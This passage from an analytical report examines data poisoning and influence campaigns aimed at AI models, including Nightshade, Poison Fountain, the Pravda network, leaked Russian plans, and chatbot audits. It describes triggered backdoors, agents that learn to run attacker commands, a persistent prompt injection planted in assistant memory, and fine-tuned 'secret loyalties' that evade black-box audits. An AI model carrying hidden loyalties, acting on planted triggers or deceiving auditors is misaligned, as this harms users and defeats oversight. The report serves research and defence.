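The researchers supplied the poison in these tests, so the results don't show that artists' pictures have changed a commercial generator. A hundred altered dragons in the collection of 600 million pictures would be outnumbered almost 3,000 to one by unaltered dragons. Poisoning is more likely to work when a company updates an existing model with a smaller batch of new pictures, which Shan and colleagues describe as common practice.

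Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use Nightshade, which is meant to damage a model for all its users. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports more than 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, but that figure includes Glaze, an older tool from Nightshade's developers that is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy one artist's style. Some people will have downloaded both tools, and others will never have posted an altered picture.

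Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, showed that a company could defeat both tools. Because anyone can download them, the researchers could make as many altered pictures as they needed and train a model to recognise the alterations. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which tests LightShed further, the model suppresses what a picture shows and amplifies the pattern left by the tool. It then estimates the alteration and subtracts it:

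cleaned picture = posted picture − estimated alteration

The same estimate gives a score for how likely it is that someone altered the picture. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones.

Detection alone might suit many artists, because a company that discards altered pictures is no longer training on their work. Removing the alteration is worse for them, since the company can then use the picture. Artists can switch to a newer tool, but like the users of Fawkes, they can't change the copies that companies already have. The researchers limit the risk by releasing LightShed's code only on request and for research, according to the LightShed project page. A detector this accurate could also count altered pictures in public datasets, which would measure Nightshade's use much better than downloads do.

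### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain has a broader aim than Nightshade. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Futurism reported in January 2026. Its members have remained anonymous, but one told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies. The member argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, which leaves only "weapons".

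Website owners take part by setting up their servers to pass crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which returns newly generated text or code. In their study of anti-AI communities, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, checked a sample of 322 by hand, and found at least one defect that looked deliberate in 68% of the sample. Some of the code had its branches reversed or called nonexistent functions, and a baseball report named a nonexistent team. Three people agreed closely on which documents were defective. Six language models given the same instructions did much worse, so a developer could not have relied on one of them to do the checking.

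Filters were especially poor at catching the code. When Zhang and colleagues ran it through the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for programming, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The pipeline checks that a file looks like code but doesn't test whether the code works. For text, the pass rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three other pipelines. Most of the rejected text failed a rule against documents in which too few words contain letters, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often.

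StarCoder2, however, was trained on code repositories, not web pages. Poison Fountain's code would enter a similar dataset only if someone uploaded it to a repository. A separate tool called Slopinator now does this automatically.

The project has grown quickly by some measures. Its developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and its supporters hope to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year. A terabyte of English text is roughly 250 billion tokens, so 40 days at that rate would match a ten-trillion-token dataset. But text served to a crawler doesn't necessarily end up in a training set. Over six months, Common Crawl stored only the 14 documents mentioned earlier, all from the developer's own server.

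Support also seems to depend heavily on one person. On the project's Reddit forum, the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts with a known author and 22.9% of the comments. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of threads, and doubts in 16.3%. Other people have built on the service. One of them made *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for online forums that plants hidden links to the poisoned pages. By default, the add-on tells crawlers not to visit those pages, so it can poison data only for companies whose crawlers ignore the request.

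Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain has changed a model. The 250 documents in the experiment the project cites all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary between documents, so its effect should be closer to general damage, which depends on the poison's share of the data. Fourteen documents among billions are very unlikely to make a measurable difference. The result could be different if a company fine-tuned a small programming model on a few thousand files, many of them from Poison Fountain.

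### Reports of poisoning that leave the model unchanged

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting instructions favourable to themselves in the memory of AI assistants. Some assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred airline, and add them to the text the model works from in later conversations. A water-filter company, for example, could hide an instruction on a web page to remember its filter as the best. If an assistant reads the page and saves the instruction, the user may get biased recommendations for months.

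The saved note is a prompt injection that lasts beyond one conversation, not data poisoning, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It affects only the user whose assistant saved it, and deleting it ends the effect. The report is still relevant to how common poisoning might be, because it shows that companies are willing to manipulate assistants for profit and that they have an easier way to do it than getting text into a training set.

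Press reports also often blur the distinction between data poisoning and retrieval manipulation. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, separate from Poison Fountain's forum, that gained 46,000 followers in about seven months. In June 2026, posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a time the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this as fact. AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" the claim. Retrieval manipulation is a more likely explanation, because a search summary usually draws on pages retrieved when the user asks a question. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire.

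The timing is clearer in a case Schneier describes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot-dog eater in his profession, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They almost certainly found the page by searching, because companies don't retrain and release their main models that fast. Despite the post's title, the case doesn't show that the page got into any training data.

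### Case lists and their critics

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies that show how the techniques are used together. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and groups those about the same event. Neither total is therefore a count of poisoning attacks. ATLAS may include an attack that a researcher demonstrated on a company's product without harming anyone, and the AI Incident Database may include a harmful mistake by a chatbot that nobody attacked.

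Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from ATLAS. They argued that an attack should count as real-world only when someone acts with malice against an organisation outside academia. By their account, three were academic experiments, three were weaknesses that outsiders found and reported, and one was a dispute between Google and Microsoft. Only one was plainly a crime, in which fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face-recognition system and collect $77 million.

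They found no clear case of poisoning by a criminal. Their summary lists two cases under poisoning, but as they describe them, neither involved altered training data. One was a printed pattern that hides a person from face recognition when worn on a hat. In the other, a company left its face-recognition data and code exposed online.

In 2011, Google planted made-up results for nonsense searches, and some of them later appeared in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Google presented this as evidence that Bing was copying from it, which Microsoft denied. The case resembled poisoning because Google altered data that a rival's system used and the system's output changed, but Google's aim was to catch a suspected copier. Raff and colleagues conclude that poisoning can be useful to defenders.

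They use the shortage of cases to argue that most companies shouldn't pay for models trained to resist attacks, because such models are usually less accurate. In their simplest calculation, the most accuracy a company should give up is

z = A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of its inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, a resistant model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points. The formula ignores the extra cost of training, treats all errors as equally costly, and assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model and gain nothing against the resistant one.

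Raff and colleagues estimate that p is close to zero for poisoning, and call attacks by outsiders "unrealistic". But their search for examples missed the four attempts on Gmail, which Bursztein had described five years earlier. The formula also suits evasion better than poisoning, because an evasion attack usually affects one input at a time, while a single successful poisoning could affect every question about water filters. For poisoning, p would have to include every input on which the planted behaviour appears, even if few people carried out attacks.

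Demonstrations are also worth recording because they can reveal a weakness before a criminal uses it. After Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains, for example, six datasets added hashes, although the researchers had found no malicious use. Raff and colleagues themselves defend research on attacks, and expect criminals to turn to machine learning as companies close off easier routes. A list can include demonstrations and still meet their criticism if it separates them from failed attempts and successful attacks.

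### Why these cases became public

The known poisoners either announced themselves or acted on a scale that was hard to miss. Nightshade's users and Poison Fountain's developer wanted attention, and the abuse of Tay was noticed within hours. The spammers who attacked Gmail had to send huge numbers of false reports to outweigh those from honest users, and the public learned of the attack only because Google chose to publish it. The sabotage by data labellers became known because a participant in the 2022 survey described it anonymously.

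None of these cases involves a commercial promoter or a state. But some promoters have already tampered with the memories of AI assistants, and the evidence about states' influence campaigns comes largely from leaks and audits.

The Gmail, Tay and Poison Fountain cases involved real attackers, but there is no public measurement of what the poison changed in any of them. The good measurements come from experiments in which researchers supplied the poison. Google could have measured the effect on Gmail by running the old and new filters on the same mail, as Bursztein recommends.

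## Leaked plans and audits of chatbot answers

States rarely announce their influence campaigns, so outsiders learn about them mainly from journalists who read leaked documents and from researchers who run audits, in which they ask chatbots prepared questions and check the answers. A leak can reveal a campaign and its aims even if no victim has noticed or disclosed it. An audit measures what chatbots say, but usually not why. A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or found it by search, or because the question suggested it.

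### The Social Design Agency files

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites (Baker and Bengani, 2026, *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*). The agency planned imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and fake think tanks, partly to influence search engines and chatbots.

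The most specific plan for chatbots concerns Germany. According to a document dated 15 January 2026, the agency had already created 200,000 web pages and had a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, which republishes an investigation by the German news site T-Online, describes the project as a self-updating German-language copy of Wikipedia. Bloomberg reports a target of 100 edited articles a month for search engines, while T-Online reports 200 for search engines and about 500 for AI platforms.

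Even at the higher rate, the agency would edit only 6,000 articles for AI platforms in a year, or 3% of the 200,000 pages. If the rest are plain copies of Wikipedia, the number of pages greatly overstates the amount of false material.

It is also unclear whether by "training" the agency meant getting pages into a developer's training data, or only getting chatbots to find them by search. The first would be data poisoning, but not the second. According to Watson, the goal was for language models to draw on the agency's material when they answered questions in German, which either route would achieve.

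Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo, so Bloomberg looked for other signs that they were genuine. European officials and researchers thought they were, partly because some proposals resembled agency documents released in 2024. Historical domain records are harder to fake than the style of a document. The files include screenshots of the system the agency used to manage 42 websites, and Baker and Bengani confirmed from domain records that all 42 had existed. Almost all were hosted at the same Russian internet address, which also appears in the files.

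*Russland weitet verdeckte Operationen gegen Deutschland aus* reports that Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, also believed the leak was real because of its circumstances, contents and chronology. Germany's domestic intelligence service was still assessing it. VSquare describes leaked agency files, possibly from the same source, with detailed plans for a provocation that led to three men being convicted in Serbia.

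### Plans, activity and results

If the files are genuine, they are strong evidence that the agency wanted to influence chatbots. The evidence that it acted on its plans is weaker but still good. One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, described a copy of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia, which held an election on 7 June. Editors would see which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own claims there, including invented crimes by a politician. Baker and Bengani found three sites of this kind, registered in January, with pages copied from Wikipedia. On one page, references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union had apparently disappeared. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted one of the sites had an office there. The sites' provider suspended all three on 9 June.

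There is no comparable evidence that the plans worked. Bloomberg reports the agency's targets for AI platforms but no results, and the agency's figures for its other work are hard to interpret. The agency credited a false story about the Ukrainian president's mother with 86 million views, but 10 million of those came from 19 of its own contractors. Views also don't show that anyone believed the story, and the agency had a reason to choose flattering numbers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

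A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely succeed for long because they lack the editors to stay up to date. That is a good reason to doubt that many people would read the agency's encyclopedias. But the encyclopedias could still affect chatbots, because a crawler can store a page even if nobody reads it and it goes offline a month later.

Another leak, in November 2026, came from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer who lives in Russia. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) links Dougan to the group behind Storm-1516, a campaign that uses fake news sites and manipulated videos. The data include messages, emails and a simulation of a program that Dougan built to spread disinformation articles in bulk using AI. The German newsroom Correctiv checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed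 having sent Dougan an email found in the leak. The program shows how easily a campaign could fill the web with text, but it doesn't show that Dougan wrote the articles for chatbots.

### The Pravda network

Much of the concern about chatbots involves a different operation, a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages between June 2023 and late October 2026. The network was adding about 18,000 articles a day. It only republishes posts from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels. A French government agency linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU sanctioned in July 2025.

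The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for what it thought the network was doing. The term means mass publication of content meant to influence what language models say, through training or retrieval. Because grooming can work through retrieval alone, evidence of it is not necessarily evidence of data poisoning.

No leaked plan states the network's purpose, so researchers have inferred it. The sites are awkward to use and attract few visitors; The Decoder reported fewer than 1,000 a day for one of them. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who coined the term, describes a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls that intent almost certain. But a contractor paid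 by the article, or trying to influence search engines, might also publish many articles that few people read.

The best evidence for the training route comes from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, which searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. DFRLab found about 40,000 in English, according to Nelly P. That is less than 2% of the number on the network's main English-language site, and most would still have to get through a developer's filters. If 7% passed, the rate Graf and colleagues measured for ordinary pages with comments, about 2,800 would remain. Removing duplicates could reduce that number further, since the articles are copies.

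A total of 2,800 is far more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the gibberish experiments. But the network's articles, like Poison Fountain's errors, don't all teach a model the same thing, and other sources contradict some of them. DFRLab also reports signs that language models have ingested the material, but a model can learn from an article without repeating its claims as true.

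### How the choice of questions changes the result

Audits have produced figures from 4% to 71%, largely because researchers asked different questions and counted different things. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose even harder cases. It looked for data voids, subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream media hardly cover, and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. The British think tank Demos put 50 claims from ten articles by one sanctioned organisation to five models in three languages, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

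The audit by Alyukov and colleagues mixed narrow claims with widely debunked ones. The German broadcaster NDR tried 30 queries, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz. The largest audit came from NATO StratCom, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

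| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| NATO StratCom, in Russian | Latvian election | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |
| NewsGuard | False stories spread by the Pravda network | Repeated a false claim | 33% |
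| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| NATO StratCom, in English | Latvian election | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 9.8% |
| NDR | Various queries | Cited the Pravda network | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | Supported a false claim | 5% |
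| NATO StratCom, in Latvian | Latvian election | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 4.0% |

The results from Alyukov and colleagues show most clearly how the choice of questions affects an audit's result, because the chatbots and the date were the same for every prompt. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, with four copies of each chatbot in each of two countries, and got 416 answers. These cited the Pravda network 34 times, always in response to the ten prompts about narrow claims. The rate was about 11% for those prompts and zero for the other three. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could have reported either figure.

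The counting rules matter almost as much. The GDI figure of about 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to dispute it. Of the answers that repeated one, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all the answers, that is

Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for similar reasons. They objected that it had used obscure prompts, had not published all of them, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own 5% figure counts only answers that supported a claim.

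Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In the NATO StratCom audit, 80% of the Russian-language answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers cited a hostile-state source, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. When the researchers asked neutrally about minority-language rights, the share fell to 56.7%. Answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Some answers stated this as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and at least one said there was no evidence for it.

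An audit's results also depend on which model it tests. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model the company had since retired and never offered in ChatGPT. NDR's test was too small to give a precise rate. If its queries were a random sample, 2 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 22%.

### Missing coverage and Russian-language sources

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained their results better than grooming did. They argued that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network on many kinds of question, not only on claims that nobody else had covered. But the two explanations are compatible, because a campaign can find or invent subjects that journalists ignore and then publish the only pages about them. The researchers accept that somebody may create a data void deliberately.

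Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects in the NATO StratCom study, so data voids don't explain the results. Language mattered more. In September 2026, before the study came out, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, said deliberate poisoning was the most likely explanation. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026), he said that Russian propaganda influenced about 40% of the answers in Russian and very few in Latvian, and that a similar test in another country had not produced such results.

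The full study, published in November, reached a different conclusion. Russian-language answers about Sweden's election cited hostile-state sources 20.9% of the time, so the problem extended beyond Latvia. The share didn't rise before the Latvian election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The lack of a rise is weak evidence against a campaign that had published its material years earlier, but the Swedish result undermines the argument that only an operation aimed at Latvia could explain the pattern.

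The Pravda network supplied only 44 of the 4,531 hostile-state citations, or 1%. The assistants much more often cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry, the news agency Sputnik and Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia that began as an edited copy of Wikipedia. The answers were generally factual, so a citation didn't usually mean the assistant had repeated a falsehood. But according to Defence24, only 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text.

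### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

None of these audits used a sample of real users' questions, so none shows how often people encounter such answers. In June 2026, the American Sunlight Project tried to estimate this for the EU. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* gives a figure of at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. The calculation has four steps:

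1. For each country, multiply the share of people who use chatbots for news by the population, and assume that each of them makes one visit a month.
2. Use Google search data to estimate what share of those visits concern Ukraine.
3. Multiply by the average number of prompts in a chatbot visit, to turn visits into answers.
4. Assume that Russia influenced about 18% of the answers.

The first step probably undercounts visits, because people who get news from a chatbot are likely to use it more than once a month. On the other hand, it applies the survey result to the whole population, including small children. The result of the second step depends on which other subjects Ukraine is compared with. If the list has only two subjects and one gets half as many searches as the other, its share is 33%, but adding more subjects would reduce it. People may also ask chatbots about different things than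 they search for on Google. The third step uses an average for visits on all subjects, but the group expects conversations about news to be longer.

The fourth step is the weakest. The 18% comes from an audit in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked four chatbots about the war in five languages. It is the share of answers that cited sources ISD attributed to the Russian state. Some questions were deliberately biased in Russia's favour, and those were more likely to produce such citations. The estimate therefore assumes that ordinary Europeans ask the same mixture of questions as the auditors did. It also counts every answer with such a citation as influenced by Russia, even if the answer quotes a Russian ministry only to disagree with it.

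The other audits show how much depends on this step. The first three steps imply

504,060 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month

If chatbots supported false claims in 5% of these, as they did in Alyukov and colleagues' study, the total would be 140,000. In the same study, 1% of answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, which would give a total of 28,000. GDI's rate of 70% would give almost 2 million. None of these totals is reliable, because the rates measure different things and all come from questions that researchers wrote.

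The American Sunlight Project calls its figure a conservative baseline, but its three reasons all concern the number of visits and prompts, so they don't show that the 18% is conservative. AI companies could replace much of the calculation with data by publishing how many people ask about Ukraine and which sources the answers cite.

### Retrieval or training

DiResta and Klonick (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew* that the sources a model learned from may differ from those it looks up. Most of the audit results concern the sources models look up. NATO StratCom tested assistants that search the web and counted the sources they cited. NewsGuard's report, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), referred to chatbots' "retrieved data", although Meduza's headline was about training data.

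The dates in some answers also suggest retrieval. In GDI's test, Claude attributed the claim about Volnoye to Russian state media reports from 19 July 2026 and described them as reports it had found. The claim was almost certainly too recent for the model to have learned it in training.

The invented hot-dog contest mentioned earlier is an especially clear example because one person made up the story and knew when it first appeared. According to Schneier's post, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search had repeated it within a day, but Claude had not. Some answers included a warning that the page might be a joke. The journalist then added the words "this is not satire" to the page, and the chatbots seemed to take the story more seriously for a while. If so, editing the page changed the answers without anyone retraining a model.

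Other pages can reverse the effect. After press coverage of the stunt had filled the data void, a reader of the blog asked the chatbot Grok the same question, and Grok replied that the journalist had published a deliberately fake article.

Different causes also need different remedies. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to leave out of its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites, or followed the wording of the question. Such a list also can't remove anything a model has already learned.

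### A test that could separate them

Researchers could distinguish the two routes by testing two versions of a model, one trained on data collected before a false claim appeared and one on data collected afterwards. They would ask both versions about the claim with search off, then again with search on. They would also need to ask about equally obscure and plausible claims that nobody had published, because a newer model might be more inclined to agree with whatever a question suggests. The table uses invented results to show the share of answers that repeat the claim.

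| Model and type of claim | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, planted claims | 4% | 35% |
| Newer model, planted claims | 16% | 40% |
| Older model, comparison claims | 5% | 5% |
| Newer model, comparison claims | 8% | 8% |

With search off, the newer model repeats the planted claims 12 percentage points more often than the older one. The comparison claims rise by 3 points, so the effect of the new training data is

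(16 − 4) − (8 − 5) = 9 percentage points

The older model can't have learned the planted claims in training, so the rise from 4% to 35% when its search is switched on measures the effect of retrieval. An ordinary audit of the newer model, with search on, would produce only the 40% figure, without showing how much of it came from training and how much from retrieval.

The test is easiest with models that anyone can download, because researchers can be sure that no hidden search is running. Developers don't always say exactly when their training data ends, so the claims should first appear well after the older model's cutoff and well before the newer one's. Questions also shouldn't give away the answer, so "Who won the contest?" is better than "Did this journalist win the contest?"

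A rise of 9 points would show that the model had learned the claim, but not where it had learned it. The Pravda network republishes state media, so the model could have learned the claim from TASS, or from a fact-checker's article that quoted it. Researchers could look for details that appear only on the network's pages. For example, NDR found translation errors in the German articles. A model that reproduced a distinctive error with search off would probably have learned it from those pages or from copies of them.

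Leaks could help researchers write better questions for auditing chatbots. The German plan doesn't name its websites, but Bloomberg has named the three Armenian websites, which were registered in January 2026 and online until June. If an archive stored their pages, researchers could compare them with the original Wikipedia articles and list every altered sentence. They could then ask models trained before and after those months about the altered facts, and use unaltered facts from the same pages as a comparison.

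## What the trend implies for future harms

There are too few confirmed attacks to show whether poisoning is becoming more common. Suppose the public learned of one attack in 2025 and three in 2026. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of the four cases would have been equally likely to fall in either year. The chance that at least three of them fell in the second year would be

(4 + 1) ÷ 2⁴ = 5/16, or about 31%

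Even a threefold rise in reported attacks would be weak evidence of a trend. A forecast has to be based on causes instead, such as what poisoning costs, who would gain from it and how long victims take to notice.

### Reasons to expect more harm

The number of documents needed for a backdoor seems to stay roughly constant as datasets grow (250 in one set of experiments), while the developer has more text to search. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate in *AI Integrity* that, to get 250 documents past a filter, an attacker needs 25,000 in the crawl if the filter catches 99% of poison and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. They estimate that even 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. But the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so it is conjecture that 250 documents would also work on a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

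Language models have made poisoned text easy to produce. Hu and colleagues had a Claude model write the documents for their agent backdoor, using 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles to keep them varied. Posting such documents is harder, because an attacker needs accounts and has to get past moderators.

The closest thing to a live demonstration comes from a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on this text, and in 2025 users could exploit the text to get past the model's safety rules. If so, one person changed a leading model without inside access. But the chatbot may have found the text by searching the web rather than learned it in training.

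There is better evidence that the targets are becoming more valuable. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also quote the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, who said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. Poisoning a chatbot to favour one water filter brings some extra sales, but poisoning a coding agent to add security weaknesses could expose thousands of organisations. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, small agents learned to run an attacker's commands from poisoned pretraining data alone. Still, more valuable targets attract every kind of attack, so attackers won't necessarily choose poisoning.

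Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its behaviour on to its successors this way. The Phantom Transfer experiments support part of this argument, since a preference passed between models from different companies through ordinary-looking answers. But those experiments covered a single generation and a simple preference, so it is conjecture that a complicated behaviour would survive several generations, each with new data and filters.

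### Reasons to expect limited harm

If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne use this arithmetic to argue that filters are too weak, but it can also support the opposite conclusion, because 250,000 documents are much easier to notice than 250. The calculation depends on the filter recognising the poison. It also leaves out the clean text that the filter discards by mistake, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of 100 trillion tokens, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

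Developers can rewrite web pages before training without having to recognise poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed nearly all the gibberish and most of the triggers, but left about two-thirds of the brand claims.

Licensing text from publishers keeps out poison that strangers post in comment sections. A publisher's staff, or someone who breaks into its systems, could still alter the text. Licensing plausibly reduces poisoning, but the effect is unmeasured because there is little public evidence about how much poison licensed collections contain.

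Later training has removed some planted behaviors more effectively than others. It mostly removed the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' tests. But in the largest model Hu and colleagues trained, the folder-name trigger produced the malicious command at least once for 92.0% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a robot-control model. Retraining on clean data for 5,000 steps reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and part of that drop was probably due to the robot getting worse at its tasks in general.

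One possible reason for the difference is that clean data often mentions cars but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

Attackers also have easier options, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers tend to use simple methods. For example, an attacker who can put Hu and colleagues' rare string in front of an agent could try prompt injection immediately instead of waiting for a developer to train a new model. A stolen password can give access to a company's files just as quickly. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect criminals to be among the main poisoners, because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill.

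Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that even people with inside access could find it much easier to swap a company's model for an altered one than to poison its data. The availability of easier methods makes poisoning less likely, but it doesn't make the victims safer overall.

### Harms by amount of poison and visibility

The reasons for limited harm apply mainly to outsiders who want a quick return. They apply less to a state or an insider who is willing to wait. The possible harms also differ in how much poison they need and how easily a developer would notice them:

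| Harm | Poison needed in experiments | How a developer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded quality | A share of the data, so the amount grows with the dataset | Routine accuracy tests |
| Biased recommendations | 0.001% of tokens shifted a small model, but larger doses mostly faded after fine-tuning | Repeated questions on the same subject |
| Insecure code or harmful commands after a trigger | 2,500 short documents had a weak effect, and 0.1% of the data had a strong one with one type of trigger | Tests that happen to include the trigger, or checks on what the agent does |
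| Hidden loyalty to a person or state | Tens of thousands of exposures to poisoned examples in fine-tuning | Checks of the training data, or questions about the right person |

Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker's purposes, because evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. A preference for one water filter is less harmful but may be harder to find, since few people would think to test for it. Backdoors can leave no sign in ordinary tests. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

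A hidden loyalty is harder to define. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a state or an AI company executive, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same research, uses the case to show what an undisclosed loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone planted it.

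In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately planted secret loyalties by fine-tuning three sizes of an open model to favour a chosen politician when a conversation met a secret condition, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. In a further set of runs, each model processed poisoned examples about 48,000 times, whereas an ordinary backdoor worked almost 100% of the time with fewer than 1,000 examples. The comparison suggests that a secret loyalty takes far more poisoned examples than a simple trigger, though the researchers didn't look for the smallest number that would create one.

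Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five kinds of prompt. None worked when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, and the best result when the auditor did know was 17%. Checking the training data was more effective. A language model that rated random samples could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, although more of the samples it flagged at that level were harmless.

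An outsider would struggle to get tens of thousands of such examples into fine-tuning data, which companies mostly keep private. An insider could add them directly, and might also know how the company's filters work.

### Why hidden harms could cost more

The damage a fault does before anyone finds it depends on how long that takes:

total damage = damage per day × days until discovery

Suppose a poisoned chatbot gives obviously wrong answers that cost its users $100,000 a day, and the developer fixes it after three days of complaints, for a total of $300,000. A coding agent that occasionally adds a security weakness might cost its users only $10,000 a day, but if nobody noticed for 270 days, the total would be $2.7 million.

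Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack of this second kind, in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent and nobody finds out for nine months. By then, companies can't tell which of their new code is safe, so they have to replace all of it. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer* that a state could plant a behaviour in peacetime that stays inactive until a crisis, when its opponents would have the least time to investigate.

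Forethought, a research organisation, is most concerned about models that do AI research. A secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they inherit the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, adds that the attacker wouldn't have to act again after compromising the first model. Both describe the danger as potentially catastrophic once AI can do this research largely by itself.

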